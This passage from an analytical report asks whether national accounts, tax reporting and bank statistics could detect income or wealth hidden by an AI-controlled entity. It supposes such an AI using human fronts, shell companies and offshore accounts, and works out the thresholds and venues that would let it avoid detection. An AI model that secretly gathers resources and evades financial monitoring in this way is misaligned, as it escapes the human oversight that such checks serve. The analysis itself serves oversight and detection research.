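Later gaps are harder to interpret. The $7.5 trillion shortfall for 2024 covers all kinds of foreign assets, so it isn't an update of Zucman's figure. Howell attributes the world's negative position largely to portfolio securities, which fits Zucman's explanation. But the position in direct investment (large stakes, such as a company's foreign subsidiaries) has recently turned negative too. Howell also mentions inconsistent valuations and multinationals' complicated ownership structures. Tax evasion by individuals therefore probably explains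 only part of the shortfall.

### How much an AI system could hide offshore

Suppose the AI-controlled entity uses a Panamanian front company to open a Swiss account and buys $50 billion of American shares through it. If Panama doesn't record the shares, the worldwide gap between recorded liabilities and recorded assets grows by $50 billion. Unlike the household discrepancy in the Fed's financial accounts, this gap also includes holding gains. If the shares double in price, the United States records a liability of $100 billion, and still no country records the asset.

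A system that grew rich by investing would be hard to identify from the worldwide gap, because holding gains on everyone else's hidden wealth widen it too. If the $4.5 trillion that Zucman found rose in price by just over 1 percent, the gap would grow by $50 billion without anyone hiding anything new. Gavrilovic and colleagues find that changes in prices and exchange rates have driven most of the recent growth in the world's recorded assets and liabilities.

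A proper detection threshold depends on how much the gap varies from year to year after adjusting for prices. The uncertainty about China's reserves in 2008 gives a rough minimum. A new holding would have had to exceed $100 billion to $200 billion to stand out from that error alone, and several hundred billion to stand out from all the errors together.

Comparing the accounts of pairs of countries could reveal smaller amounts of hidden wealth in some places. A hidden $50 billion might be noticeable in the shares of a small country whose liabilities normally match what foreigners report owning. The same amount in Luxembourg funds would have been harder to notice, because $900 billion there already had no known owner. Hidden AI wealth would therefore be hardest to detect in the same funds and banks that human tax evaders use.

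Zucman's method also needed the hidden wealth to distort the accounts in the same direction everywhere. Money that only passes through a country, as it did at one Estonian bank branch, adds to both inflows and outflows and can cancel out. Offshore portfolios add to recorded liabilities but not to recorded assets, so their effects add up to a gap of trillions. Economists had known since the 1970s that the world's accounts showed more investment income paid than received, but Zucman did not publish his estimate until 2013, and it did not identify any account holders.

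### What banks now report

Governments had to rely on banks to identify account owners, and owners could easily avoid disclosure under the early rules. From July 2005, a European Union directive required Swiss banks to withhold tax on interest earned by EU residents, but only on accounts in the residents' own names. Many owners appear to have responded by holding their accounts through companies. Between December 2004 and December 2005, Europeans' share of one type of Swiss deposit fell by 10 percentage points, while the share attributed to tax havens such as Panama rose by 8 points.

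After the financial crisis, the G20 group of large economies pressed tax havens to sign treaties promising to provide bank information on request. In the second chapter of Zucman's thesis, he and Niels Johannesen find that the treaties brought little money home, and that some of the money moved to the havens that had cooperated least. Such a treaty also helps a tax office only if it already knows whom to ask about.

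Under the Common Reporting Standard, an agreement that Switzerland and many other offshore centres have since adopted, banks report foreign customers' balances and investment income every year, and governments automatically pass the reports to the customers' home countries. The French tax office would now learn about the woman's Swiss account without having to ask, even if it had no reason to suspect her. If the customer is a company that mainly holds investments, the bank must also report who controls it, so a Panamanian front company is less useful than it was in 2005.

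These reports do not necessarily improve the international accounts. If French statisticians don't receive or use what the tax office learns, the woman's shares will still be missing from France's recorded assets even after she pays tax on them. The worldwide gap could therefore remain large even as tax evasion fell.

If an AI system controlled the Panamanian company through a human front, the bank would report that person as the one in control, so the standard would have the same limit as ownership records. A tax office could ask how someone with no known fortune came to control $50 billion, but it might not ask if the person declared the income and paid the tax.

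## Underground production that statistical offices add to GDP

Tax offices and banks learn about only some of the income that people hide, so statistical offices estimate the rest and add it to the national accounts. BEA's GDI figures, for example, include more than $1 trillion a year in undeclared income. A hidden AI business would be one of many undeclared earners, so statisticians might count some of its income without knowing that it existed.

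| Country and year | What the statistical office adds | Amount | Share of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 2022 | Income of unincorporated businesses | $624 billion | 2.4% |
| | Corporate profits | $600 billion | 2.3% |
| | Wages | $139 billion | 0.5% |
| Italy, 2024 | Income that businesses under-declare | €107.6 billion | 4.9% |
| | Irregular work | €80.3 billion | 3.6% |
| | Rents, tips and a balancing item | €10.6 billion | 0.5% |
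| | Illegal trades | €19.8 billion | 0.9% |
| United Kingdom, 2009 | Drugs and prostitution | £10 billion | 0.7% |

The American amounts come from BEA's *Net profit (less loss) of nonfarm proprietorships and partnerships*, *Corporate profits* and *Total wages and salaries, BLS*, and their shares of GDP assume a 2022 GDP of about $26 trillion. The Italian figures come from Teleborsa's *Istat, economia non osservata a 218,2 miliardi nel 2024 (9,9% del Pil)* (2026) and Cosenza Channel's *Esplode il lavoro nero*. The British total comes from *Counting the wages of sin*, published by ISER, a research institute at the University of Essex.

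The three American allowances add up to $1.36 trillion, more than twice the $557 billion threshold for the gap between GDP and GDI. Somewhat less than the full $1.36 trillion ends up in GDI, because BEA later removes items such as income that one partnership receives from another.

### How BEA corrects tax returns

BEA's *Nonfarm Proprietors' Income* (2023), another chapter of its handbook, shows how the agency adjusted tax data for 2017. Unincorporated nonfarm businesses reported a net profit of $825.1 billion on their tax returns. BEA added $605.0 billion for misreporting, and its other corrections lowered the total to $1,088.1 billion. The misreporting adjustment has made up about half of nonfarm proprietors' income in the national accounts since the 1970s.

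Most people who hide business income file a tax return but leave some of that income out. The IRS audits a selection of returns to estimate how much is missing. BEA uses the estimates for the years they cover and interpolates for the years in between. The IRS combines the missing income of partnerships with that of S corporations (a type of company whose owners pay the tax on the company's profits), so BEA divides the total according to the receipts each group reported.

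Other people file no tax return. The Census Bureau looks for them by matching households' answers to its Current Population Survey with tax records. If a plumber reports self-employment income in the survey but has not filed a return, that income goes into the estimate.

The audit results are old by the time BEA uses them. The Overshoot notes that the latest results available in 2023 covered 2014 to 2016. BEA's handbook lists the results for 2017 to 2019 as projections, and describes the method for later years as "judgmentally extrapolating". If an AI system began hiding income in 2025, BEA would therefore be adjusting for evasion based on what people did before 2020.

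### What the correction would do to an AI business

Suppose the front for the AI consultancy is a self-employed person who sells $10 billion of advice to carmakers and declares $4 billion. In 2017 BEA added 73 cents for every dollar of profit on tax returns. At that rate it would add $2.9 billion, so GDI would include $6.9 billion of the consultancy's income. GDP would include all $10 billion through the price of the cars, so the gap between GDP and GDI would be $3.1 billion, compared with $6 billion without the adjustment.

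The allowance makes the business harder to detect. A front that declared 40 percent of its income would have an 80 percent chance of detection at about $1.8 trillion of value added, compared with about $930 billion without the allowance.

The accounts would also be wrong if the front declared the full $10 billion, because the same rate would add $7.3 billion that did not exist. BEA does not apply one fixed rate, since it takes its estimates from IRS studies where it can. But any allowance it projects from past evasion will be wrong for a newcomer that underreports at a different rate than the people the IRS audited.

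A human front who filed no tax return would add to the allowance only if the Census Bureau interviewed them and they reported the income. The matching also requires a valid Social Security number. An AI system operating without a human front has no household to interview and no Social Security number, so the method would miss it.

The allowance could also be right by accident, for instance if an AI system took all the customers of human consultants who had been hiding the same amount.

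If the AI system earned its income through a single front, later audits would probably miss it, because they cover only a sample of tax returns. If the system spread its business over 10,000 fronts with $1 million each, the sample would be more likely to include a few of them, and the IRS's estimate of evasion would rise. BEA would then add the income to GDI several years late and treat it as ordinary evasion by self-employed people.

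### The allowance compared with the noise

The gap between GDP and GDI has a standard deviation of about $224 billion. A one-sixth error in BEA's $1.36 trillion of allowances would be about as large.

BEA has made errors almost that large in one of the three. Mataloni, Turner and McCulla (2023) report in *Improved Estimates of the National Economic Accounts* that new IRS audit data led BEA to lower its estimates of the income of unincorporated businesses for 2017 to 2020. The cuts ranged from $50 billion to $78 billion a year and averaged $66 billion, or about 11 percent of the allowance BEA now uses for those years.

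Older figures differ more. *NIPA Adjustments for Misreporting of Tax Return Information in Personal Income, 2004*, a table from an article by Mark Ledbetter, puts the misreported income of unincorporated businesses at $356.7 billion for 2004. BEA's current series has $465.3 billion for that year, 30 percent more. Some of the difference may come from definitions, because the older table covers only personal income, and companies can also own partnerships.

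Errors that change from one year to the next are more of a problem than constant ones, which become part of the baseline. From 2002 to 2022, the three allowances together grew by an average of $34 billion a year, but they jumped by $238 billion in 2010 and by $237 billion in 2021. (These totals are calculations from the three series, not published estimates.)

Most of the 2021 jump was in the allowance for corporate profits, which rose 42 percent, from $426 billion to $606 billion. Recorded profits rose 23 percent. The series has no note explaining the jump. If BEA had left this allowance at its 2020 level and changed nothing else, the 2021 discrepancy would have been about $218 billion instead of $38 billion.

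Companies may really have hidden that much more in 2021. Either way, BEA's estimate of ordinary evasion can move by an amount close to a normal year's noise. That makes it less likely that an analyst looking for AI income could lower the $557 billion threshold by subtracting human evasion first. It does not raise the threshold, because errors in the allowances are already part of the variation in the discrepancy.

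### Hidden workers in Italy

Italy's statistical office, Istat, relies less on tax audits. Its *Economy* page lists the "non-observed economy", Istat's term for hidden and illegal production together, at €218.2 billion for 2024, or 9.9 percent of GDP.

To estimate irregular work, Istat compares the jobs people report in surveys with those employers have registered. If a builder says he worked all year and no employer has a record of him, Istat adds an estimate of what he produced. The AI consultancy has no workers, so this method would add nothing for it. The allowance for under-declared business income would include the consultancy only if Istat judged the front's declared sales or costs implausible.

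A smaller item could be more useful. According to hashtagsicilia's *Economia sommersa, in Italia un giro d'affari da quasi 200 miliardi* (2026), which reprints Istat's definitions, Istat also adds an amount that emerges when it reconciles its estimates of supply and demand. Suppose an AI system sells households €10 billion of financial advice, and the households report the purchases but no business reports the sales. Istat might accept the households' figure and raise its estimate of output to match. GDP would then include the AI system's income as part of the underground economy.

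Istat publishes the balancing item together with undeclared rents and tips. In Istat's *Non-Observed Economy in National Accounts* (2025) and the 2024 figures, the combined total stays between €9.5 billion and €12.2 billion from 2020 to 2024, so another €10 billion would roughly double it. Relative to GDP, that €10 billion is equivalent to about $140 billion in the United States, well below the American threshold. But Istat might instead decide that households had overstated their spending, which would leave the total unchanged. Istat also warns that it cannot tell how much of the balancing item is missed underground activity and how much is purely statistical.

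Istat also revises its estimates after publication. Its *L'economia non osservata nei conti nazionali* (2023) put the non-observed economy at €192 billion in 2021, or 10.5 percent of GDP. Two years later, Istat put the 2021 figure at €184 billion, or 10.0 percent. That €8 billion revision is larger than the non-observed economy's growth in 2024, which was €0.6 billion.

### Drugs and prostitution

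European Union rules require member countries to count three illegal trades in GDP: drugs, prostitution and tobacco smuggling. The United Kingdom, then a member, first included drugs and prostitution in 2014, as Patterson (2014) explains in *Sex, Drugs and GDP*. The Independent's *Drugs and prostitution 'worth £10bn to UK economy'* gives the 2009 figures as £5.3 billion for prostitution and £4.4 billion for drugs.

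Nobody files accounts for illegal trades such as drug dealing, so the Office for National Statistics (ONS) multiplies an estimated quantity by an estimated price. If 1,000 people each make 500 sales a year at £50, sales are £25 million. GDP should include only the value added, so the ONS must also estimate and subtract what the sellers spent on supplies. ANSA's *Aumenta il sommerso e l'illegale vale 218,2 miliardi nel 2024* reports that consumers in Italy spent €16.8 billion on illegal drugs in 2024 and that the trade's value added was €14.9 billion.

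The estimates of quantity are weak. *Sex and Drugs included in Measured UK GDP* (Riley, 2014) points out that the ONS had no yearly figures for the number of prostitutes, so it assumed that the number rises and falls with the male population aged 16 and over. If half of the prostitutes stopped working one year, the estimate would hardly change. *Counting the wages of sin*, by a researcher who helped to review the method for the ONS, asks whether such estimates can be accurate enough to be worth making.

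A formula of this kind gives the same estimate when a new seller enters the market. It also leaves out any trade that is not on the list, so an AI system that sold hacking services would add nothing to the illegal production counted in European GDP.

BEA still leaves illegal trades out of US GDP. *Including Illegal Activity in the U.S. National Economic Accounts* (Soloveichik 2019) estimates that including them would have added more than 1 percent to GDP in 2017. econlife (2019) breaks the total down into $111 billion for drugs, $109 billion for theft from businesses, $10 billion for prostitution and $4 billion for gambling. Without the theft, the total would be about 0.6 percent of GDP, close to the British figure.

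Some underground production could soon enter GDP without anyone producing more. In *Tracking Cannabis in the National Accounts*, Soloveichik (2026) prepares for the possibility that the federal government will reclassify cannabis.

### Italy's correction of 1987

Statistical offices have sometimes added far more than this at once. When Italy included its shadow economy in the official accounts in 1987, its GDP rose by 18 percent, enough to overtake the United Kingdom's, according to The Conversation. Volterra's *Exciting times at the Office for National Statistics* puts the increase at nearly 20 percent and notes that Italians did not suddenly become richer.

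Eighteen percent of US GDP in 2025 would be $5.5 trillion, about ten times the one-year threshold. The Italian case is only a partial guide to hidden AI activity, because Italians knew that many of their neighbours worked off the books, and statisticians could ask them about it. Istat would have no reason to look for an AI business that nobody suspected.

### Estimates from cash and from models

One method some economists use to estimate the shadow economy without audits or surveys relies on cash use, on the theory that people who evade tax prefer banknotes. Suppose a country normally needs $10 of cash for every $100 of recorded output, and the amount rises to $12. If hidden work needs cash at the same rate, the extra $2 implies $20 of hidden output. If hidden work needs twice as much cash, because nobody pays for it by card, it implies only $10. Economists cannot determine the right rate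 from this method, yet the estimate depends almost entirely on that rate.

A second method uses a statistical model that combines supposed causes of hidden work, such as high taxes and unemployment, with supposed signs of it, such as the use of cash. The model produces an index of how the shadow economy has changed, but not of its size, so economists have to assume a starting level. If the index rises by a tenth, an economist who assumes the shadow economy started at 10 percent of GDP will report 11 percent, and one who assumes 20 percent will report 22 percent.

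These models might pick up activity that auditors never find. When a model's estimate is much higher than the official allowance, the difference gives some indication of how uncertain the true amount is, but it is not an estimate of what GDP leaves out. Official GDP already includes an allowance for hidden production, so adding the model's whole estimate would count some of that production twice.

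A more basic problem with applying the models to AI income is that they are based on the habits of human evaders. An AI system paid by bank transfer or in cryptocurrency would not increase demand for banknotes, and a rise in unemployment would not lead it to hide more income.

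## Ireland and Estonia: large sums in small economies

The $557 billion threshold for the United States is larger than the GDP of most countries. A sum too small to notice in the US accounts can therefore greatly change those of a smaller economy, as happened in Ireland in 2015. But the sum has to be counted as production to have this effect. One bank branch in Estonia handled about ten times the country's yearly GDP over nine years, with almost no effect on GDP.

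### Ireland's 26 percent growth

In July 2016, Ireland's Central Statistics Office (CSO) announced that GDP had grown by 26.3 percent in 2015, from €193.2 billion to €243.9 billion. Employment grew by only 2.6 percent and consumer spending by 4.5 percent, according to the CSO's *Ireland's Economic Growth Figures* (2016). The earlier estimate of GDP growth had been 7 percent. Khder, Montornès and Ragache, in *Irish GDP Growth in 2015*, attribute the revision to multinational companies that moved existing intangible assets, such as patents and licences, to Ireland.

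Suppose an Irish company pays a factory in China $200 to make a phone, an arrangement called contract manufacturing, and then sells the phone in Germany for $600. The phone never passes through Ireland, but because the Irish company owns it, Ireland records a $600 export and a $200 import. If a foreign company in the same group owns the phone's patents, the Irish company also pays that company a royalty, which Ireland records as an imported service.

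| | Patents held abroad | Patents held in Ireland |
|---|---|---|
| Export of the phone | $600 | $600 |
| Payment to the factory | −$200 | −$200 |
| Royalty | −$380 | $0 |
| Addition to Irish GDP | $20 | $400 |

Moving the patents to Ireland raises Irish GDP by $380 per phone, although phone production and sales do not increase. Connolly (2017), a CSO statistician, explains in *Global Production and Economic Globalization* that royalties had largely offset the exports from contract manufacturing before 2015. Once the royalties stopped, Ireland's trade surplus rose from €35 billion to €70 billion.

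The companies reported these activities to the CSO, so they were not concealing them. The case resembles the front that declares all its income, except that the economy was small enough for the income to stand out. The July revision raised GDP by €41.2 billion. At $1.20 to the euro, that is less than $50 billion, and a hidden sum of that size in the United States would have only about an 8 percent chance of triggering the one-year alarm. In *Irish GDP revision* (2016), Eurostat expected the same change to add only 0.3 to 0.4 percent to the European Union's GDP.

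Even in Ireland, the CSO did not publish the 26.3 percent figure until more than 18 months after the largest known relocation took effect on 1 January 2015.

### How an outsider identified Apple

The law requires the CSO to keep companies' data confidential. After the relocations it withheld some of its usual tables, because a reader could have worked out one company's figures from them. Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, had access to the data but also refused to name the companies. Confidentiality was still a problem in July 2026, when the CSO had to republish three tables that it had first released "without sufficient data suppression", according to its *Information Note Annual National Accounts 2025* (2026).

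The economist Seamus Coffey nevertheless identified Apple as a main cause in his blog post *What Apple did next* (2018). He started from a European Commission decision on Apple's Irish taxes, which showed that an Apple subsidiary with no tax residence in any country had about $68 billion of sales and $25 billion of profit in 2014. The decision also showed that Apple had reorganised at the start of 2015, but the Commission had redacted the details of the new structure.

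Coffey then looked for sudden changes in Irish statistics in the first quarter of 2015. Goods exports in the national accounts had jumped by about €15 billion a quarter, but almost none of the increase appeared in the trade statistics, which mostly count goods that physically leave the country, and this pointed to contract manufacturing. Companies' depreciation had risen by more than €6 billion a quarter, so they must have acquired valuable assets. Their debts to related companies abroad had also risen, by about €250 billion.

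The CSO no longer published separate figures for research assets and transport equipment, which includes leased aircraft, but Coffey could still calculate their combined value, which had risen by €260 billion in a year. Even 1,000 large second-hand aircraft at €30 million each would account for only €30 billion, so the remaining €230 billion had to be mostly intellectual property.

In November 2017, after a leak of documents about its taxes, Apple said it had run all its Irish operations through Irish-resident companies since 2015. Coffey took this as confirmation of the link he had drawn between Apple and the assets, though that link remains an inference. He also accepted that other companies had contributed to the revision.

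The statistics showed when the change happened, how large it was and what kind of asset was involved, but Coffey needed the Commission's decision and Apple's statement to identify the company responsible. A hidden AI business would be harder to identify, because its controller would have no reason to publish a statement and investigators might not know there was anyone to look for.

### Why Ireland created another measure of income

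Gross national income (GNI) leaves out profits that belong to foreigners, but it did not remove most of the distortion, because it includes depreciation. Suppose the Irish phone company's patents lose $250 of value for each phone it sells. The foreign owner's profit is then $150 of the $400 added to GDP. GNI leaves out that $150 but still rises by $250 per phone.

Depreciation in Ireland doubled from €31 billion in 2014 to €62 billion in 2015. Without adjusting for inflation, Connolly puts growth in 2015 at 32.4 percent for GDP, 24.1 percent for GNI and 6.4 percent for net national income, which excludes depreciation.

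The CSO therefore asked a group of economists, officials and other users of its data for a better measure. The group recommended modified gross national income (GNI*), which excludes the depreciation of relocated assets and the effect of companies that have moved their headquarters to Ireland. In 2016, GNI* was €189 billion and GDP was €276 billion, according to The Irish Times' *CSO acknowledges problems with headline indicators*.

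GNI* gives a better idea of what Irish residents earn, but an analyst who looked only at GNI* could miss an AI business. If a front moved valuable software to Ireland and charged foreign customers to use it, GNI* would exclude the software's depreciation. If the front's owner were foreign, GNI* would also exclude the rest of the profit, which would leave the country.

### €200 billion through one bank branch

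Danske Bank, the largest bank in Denmark, acquired an Estonian bank in 2007 and later turned it into a branch. Between 2007 and 2015, about 10,000 of the branch's customers belonged to a group called the Non-Resident Portfolio. The most common countries of registration for these customers were Russia, the United Kingdom and the British Virgin Islands.

Bruun & Hjejle, a law firm hired by Danske Bank, reported in its *Report on the Non-Resident Portfolio at Danske Bank's Estonian branch* (2018) that about €200 billion flowed through these customers' accounts. The total counts money that arrived from outside the group and then left it again. Money that left the branch and later came back would count twice, so the total doesn't measure anyone's wealth. It is also not an estimate of laundered money. The investigators found the vast majority of the 6,200 customers they had examined suspicious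 and expected a large part of the payments to be suspicious too, but they had no accurate figure.

Estonia's GDP was then roughly €20 billion a year. The flow through Danske Bank's Estonian branch may have exceeded that in 2013, the peak year. bne IntelliNews' *New report alleges Danske Bank's Estonian branch handled up to €26bn* cites an earlier investigation that put that year's transactions at close to $30 billion.

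Suppose a company registered in London receives €1 million from Russia in its account in Tallinn and sends the money to Turkey the next day. Estonia has produced only the bank's service, so only the bank's fee counts towards GDP. Overnight, the bank owes the London company €1 million and has a matching claim on another bank. Both entries disappear when the money leaves. Net errors and omissions stay at zero because the bank recorded the money both coming in and going out.

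The branch's deposits show how briefly the money stayed. The group held €0.4 billion at the end of 2007 and €1.0 billion at the end of 2014, compared with an average flow of €22 billion a year. On average, therefore, a euro spent only about one to two weeks in the branch. (The calculations in the rest of this section are not published estimates.)

The bank earned about 1.5 billion Danish kroner directly from its non-resident customers over the nine years, which ERR News' *Audit* converts to roughly €200 million. That is about €22 million a year, or one euro of income for every €1,000 of payments. If the noise in Estonia's accounts were the same share of GDP as in the United States, a new activity would have needed about €360 million of value added a year to stand out. At Danske's rate of income, earning that much would take payments of €360 billion a year, 16 times the average flow.

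In Ireland, by contrast, the July revision raised exports by €56.6 billion and GDP by €41.2 billion, or about 73 cents of GDP for each euro of exports. The Irish companies owned the goods and earned a large profit on them, whereas Danske took a small fee on other people's money.

### How the Danske case came to light

Payment statistics were a better place to look than GDP. Estonia's central bank, Eesti Pank, recorded €887.6 billion of cross-border transactions between 2008 and 2015, and the flow through Danske equalled more than a fifth of that, according to Graphic News' *Europe's €200bn "dirty money" scandal* (2018). Eesti Pank considered the national total fairly ordinary by international standards.

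The figures for individual banks were much more unusual. Eesti Pank's *Exceptional release of cross-border payments made by banks in Estonia* (2018) shows that Danske handled a large share of the country's international payments, although it and the smaller Versobank together had only about 10 percent of Estonian bank assets. Confidentiality rules prevented Eesti Pank from publishing these figures until the banks asked it to, almost three years after Danske had closed the accounts.

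As early as 2007, Estonia's financial supervisor had criticised the bank's controls, and the Russian central bank had warned of possible tax evasion and money laundering worth "billions of rubles monthly". Danske did not act effectively on either warning. The Estonian branch had its own computer system, many of its documents were in Estonian or Russian, and managers in Copenhagen believed the branch's controls were adequate.

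In 2013, a bank that processed the branch's dollar payments ended the relationship because of concerns about money laundering. Later that year, a branch employee reported the problem within Danske, and internal auditors found serious failures in early 2014. Danske closed most of the accounts in 2015. Press reports from 2017 led to the full investigation, and the chief executive resigned when Danske published the results in September 2018.

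The Estonian and Danish supervisors disagree about how much the early inspections found. *The internal report of Danske is clear evidence* (2018), by the Estonian supervisor Finantsinspektsioon, treats the investigation as confirmation of the supervisor's own work since 2007. The Danish FSA maintains that neither Danske nor the Estonians had identified problems anywhere near the eventual scale. In either case, the evidence came from inspections, business partners and staff, not from the national accounts.

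### What one percent of GDP is worth

The table shows how the threshold in money changes with the size of the economy if noise is the same share of GDP as in the United States. Ireland's annual GDP is estimated as four times the €159 billion reported for the third quarter of 2026 in The Irish Times' *GDP continues to rise, but pace of economic growth begins to slow* (2026). The GDP figures for Estonia and the Cayman Islands are rough assumptions about the current size of their economies.

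| Economy | Yearly GDP | 1% of GDP | Threshold at 1.8% of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | $30.8 trillion | $308 billion | $557 billion |
| Ireland | €636 billion | €6.4 billion | €11.5 billion |
| Estonia | €40 billion | €400 million | €720 million |
| Cayman Islands | $7 billion | $70 million | $130 million |

For Ireland, €11.5 billion is almost certainly too low, because a few companies can move the country's GDP by several percent. In March 2026, the CSO (2026) estimated that GDP had grown by 12.3 percent in 2025. By July, the CSO (2026) had cut the estimate to 8.0 percent, a change of more than €20 billion.

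A rough alternative is to look for unusual growth. From 2022 to 2025, Irish GDP growth was 8.2, −3.3, 3.6 and 8.0 percent, with a standard deviation of 5.4 percentage points. The usual test then gives a threshold of about 13 percent of GDP, or €85 billion. Four years are too few for a reliable estimate, but the result suggests that new activity has become hard to detect in the Irish accounts. If another company added €41 billion to GDP today, the test would have only about a one in three chance of detecting it.

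Modified domestic demand, which measures spending by consumers, government and investors without the largest distortions caused by multinationals, is much steadier. It would do little to reveal an AI business that sold its services abroad, because it excludes exports.

As in the United States, none of these thresholds applies to income that GDP and GDI both omit, however small the country.

### Would hidden wealth avoid small economies?

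An AI system that had to declare its income somewhere would have good reason to choose a large economy. The $10 billion consultancy would be 0.03 percent of US GDP, but more than a fifth of Estonia's, and it would be larger than the rest of the Cayman Islands' economy. A statistical office in a small country would probably contact a new company of that size, if only to check the figures. The CSO knew which companies had caused the Irish jump, though it did not tell the public.

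If an AI system only wanted to hold or move money, a large portfolio would stand out as little in a small financial centre as in the Luxembourg funds that Zucman studied, because these centres routinely handle sums many times their GDP. Danske's customers chose Estonia, but this is weak evidence of a general preference for small countries. Estonia also had close economic ties with Russia, and similar flows through larger countries may have gone unnoticed.

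An AI system could therefore earn its income in the United States and keep it in the Cayman Islands, and little of this would show in either country's GDP. It would still need banks to move the money between them. A bank normally sees only the accounts immediately before and after its own customer in a chain of payments, so it may not know where the money started or who finally receives it. Danske's Estonian branch had handled dollar payments for six years under Danske's ownership before the bank cut them off in 2013.

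## The size of the declared AI sector against the noise

The $10 billion consultancy is invented, so the openly reported AI industry gives a more realistic idea of how much AI systems can earn and how well economists can measure it. *Measuring the AI Economy* (Korinek and McKelvey, 2026) estimates the industry's US output at about $250 billion in 2025. That is 0.8 percent of GDP, slightly more than the $224 billion standard deviation of the gap between GDP and GDI.

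Suppose an activity that large had hidden all its income while its business customers recorded what they paid. The one-year test, with its 5 percent false alarm rate, would have had only about a 30 percent chance of raising an alarm. (This figure and the conversions below are calculations, not published estimates.)

### How Korinek and McKelvey reach $250 billion

The US economic accounts have no line for AI, as *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA's Industry Economic Accounts* points out. The industry's sales are spread across cloud computing, software, professional services and other categories, so Korinek and McKelvey estimate its size starting from the computers.

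They imagine that every American AI data centre and laboratory is on an island. The island's GDP is the value of what it produces minus what it buys from the rest of the economy. They estimate it in five steps:

1. They take projections of the electricity that AI data centres use. From the power rating of each type of chip and its share of the total stock, they calculate how many hours the chips ran.
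2. They multiply those hours by the hourly price of renting each type of chip, using the cheapest contract rate available. This values the computing at $219 billion in 2025, up from $37 billion in 2023.
3. They assume that half of the computing goes into training and research, which produce new models, and half into inference, which means running the models for users.
4. They multiply the inference half by 1.5 to estimate what AI companies charge for their services.
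5. They subtract electricity and labour, which come from outside the island.

| 2025 | $ billion |
|---|---|
| Training and research computing | 109.6 |
| AI services | 164.4 |
| Electricity | −11.9 |
| Labour for AI services | −11.0 |
| Data centre labour | −0.4 |
| AI output | 250.7 |

The island also has to import its chips and buildings, but they count as investment once they arrive, so the two entries cancel out.

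As a check, Korinek and McKelvey also estimated worldwide computing from chip sales, and the two methods roughly agreed after allowing for the difference in coverage. This agreement supports their estimate of the amount of computing, but not the equal split or the 1.5 multiplier, for which they had little data. If rental prices were 20 percent lower than assumed, AI output would be $53 billion lower. A multiplier of 1.3 would lower it by $22 billion, and raising inference's share of the computing to 60 percent would add $9 billion. Small changes in the assumptions can change the total by more than the consultancy's income.

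### Why the quality-adjusted figure grows so fast

Korinek and McKelvey's measure of AI output grew by about 145 percent in dollar terms in 2025. They estimate that it grew by more than 2,600 percent after adjusting for quality.

Most of the difference comes from the price of inference. AI companies charge business users by the token, which is roughly a fragment of a word. For a model of a given ability, the price per token fell by about 97 percent a year, so a dollar bought 35 times as many tokens. But models also used about 2.2 times as many tokens to answer a question, so a dollar bought only about 16 times as much useful output. Spending on inference rose 2.4-fold, so output rose roughly 39-fold (2.4 × 16).

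Training output grew about ninefold, because computing tripled and better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given result to about a third. Averaging this with the other half of AI production gives a 24-fold increase overall. The final growth rate is higher because the electricity and labour that Korinek and McKelvey subtract grew more slowly.

By this measure, AI output in 2025 was worth $31.2 trillion at 2023 prices, more than the whole US economy produced that year, though nobody would have bought that much at those prices. Conversable Economist's *Is GDP Failing to Capture AI* (2026) makes a similar objection, that extra speed and power may be worth less and less to users beyond some point. Korinek and McKelvey accept that the link between test scores and economic value is uncertain. Their upper bound is that the quality gains would have added 4 percentage points to real GDP growth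 in 2025, which assumes the gains passed fully into final products.

The dollar figure is the right one to compare with the noise, because the discrepancy is also measured in dollars and an AI system can only save or spend what somebody pays it.

### What Goldman Sachs could not find in GDP

The bank Goldman Sachs makes a different comparison, which starts from what companies report. Business Insider's *AI's economic boost isn't showing up in GDP* describes a research note from September 2025, and *AI has added $160 billion to ‘true GDP’ since 2022* (Lichtenberg, 2025) explains what the bank's economists subtracted.

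| Change since 2022 | $ billion |
|---|---|
| Revenue of US companies supplying AI infrastructure | +400 |
| Less higher prices, foreign sales of goods made abroad, and imported inputs | −240 |
| Real activity in the United States | +160 |
| Of which GDP includes | +45 |
| Of which GDP leaves out | +115 |

The $240 billion should not be in real GDP, which excludes price increases and goods produced abroad. If a company spends $10 billion on an American data centre, including $7.5 billion on imported computers, BEA adds $10 billion of investment and subtracts $7.5 billion of imports, so GDP rises by $2.5 billion. These proportions are realistic, since The Spokesman-Review's *This economic idea transfixed Wall Street and Washington* reports that computer equipment makes up about three-quarters of a data centre's cost and that American chip companies manufacture much of it in Asia.

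Goldman's remaining $115 billion is more likely to be true mismeasurement. BEA counts a purchase as investment if the buyer will use it in production for more than a year, according to The Overshoot's *The Macro Impact of AI on GDP*. It doesn't count inputs that businesses use up, such as electricity, separately from the final product. BEA has usually treated computer chips as inputs of this kind, since manufacturers build them into laptops and other products for sale. But a chip in a data centre can run for years. If a company imports $1 billion of such chips and BEA records the import but not the investment, GDP is $1 billion too low.

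Goldman also estimated that GDP leaves out about $75 billion spent on developing AI models and business software in the cloud. Training a model that a company will use for several years resembles other research, which BEA already counts as investment, so there is a good case for including the cost. But the cloud computing used to answer this month's customer questions is like electricity, and BEA is right not to count it separately in GDP.

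An earlier Goldman note, partly reprinted in Slashdot's *Goldman Sachs* (2025), broke down a similar gap. AI infrastructure companies' revenue had risen by more than $340 billion by the end of 2024, but AI-related investment in GDP had risen by only $42 billion. Higher profit margins accounted for $30 billion of the difference and foreign revenue for $130 billion. BEA's methods might account for about $100 billion, which left about $50 billion unexplained. That remainder equals the income of five consultancies, but it could arise without anyone hiding anything.

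Economists still disagree about how much GDP misses. Morningstar's *5 myths about AI’s economic impact, and what the data actually shows* estimates that AI investment added 0.4 percentage points to measured growth in 2025, and would have added 0.6 if BEA had measured computer equipment properly, a difference of about $60 billion. Goldman's economists put the contribution of AI investment that year at "basically zero", according to The Spokesman-Review, while other economists had credited AI with 39 or 92 percent of the year's growth. These estimates partly measure different things. Morningstar argues that the zero figure omits buildings, other equipment, and spending on AI services that the accounts already treat as investment.

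Better data on company spending would only partly settle the dispute. Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026), in *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, a note by Federal Reserve economists, explain that the investment figures of large technology companies mix AI with other projects. The figures also increasingly understate AI infrastructure, because the companies are leasing more of their data centres. Axios' *Quantifying the AI boom crowding-out effect* (2026) reports a Goldman estimate of about $600 billion for AI investment in 2026. Although larger than the $557 billion detection threshold, this estimate is not comparable to it, because companies report the spending openly and much of it pays for imports.

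### How an undercount could mask hidden income

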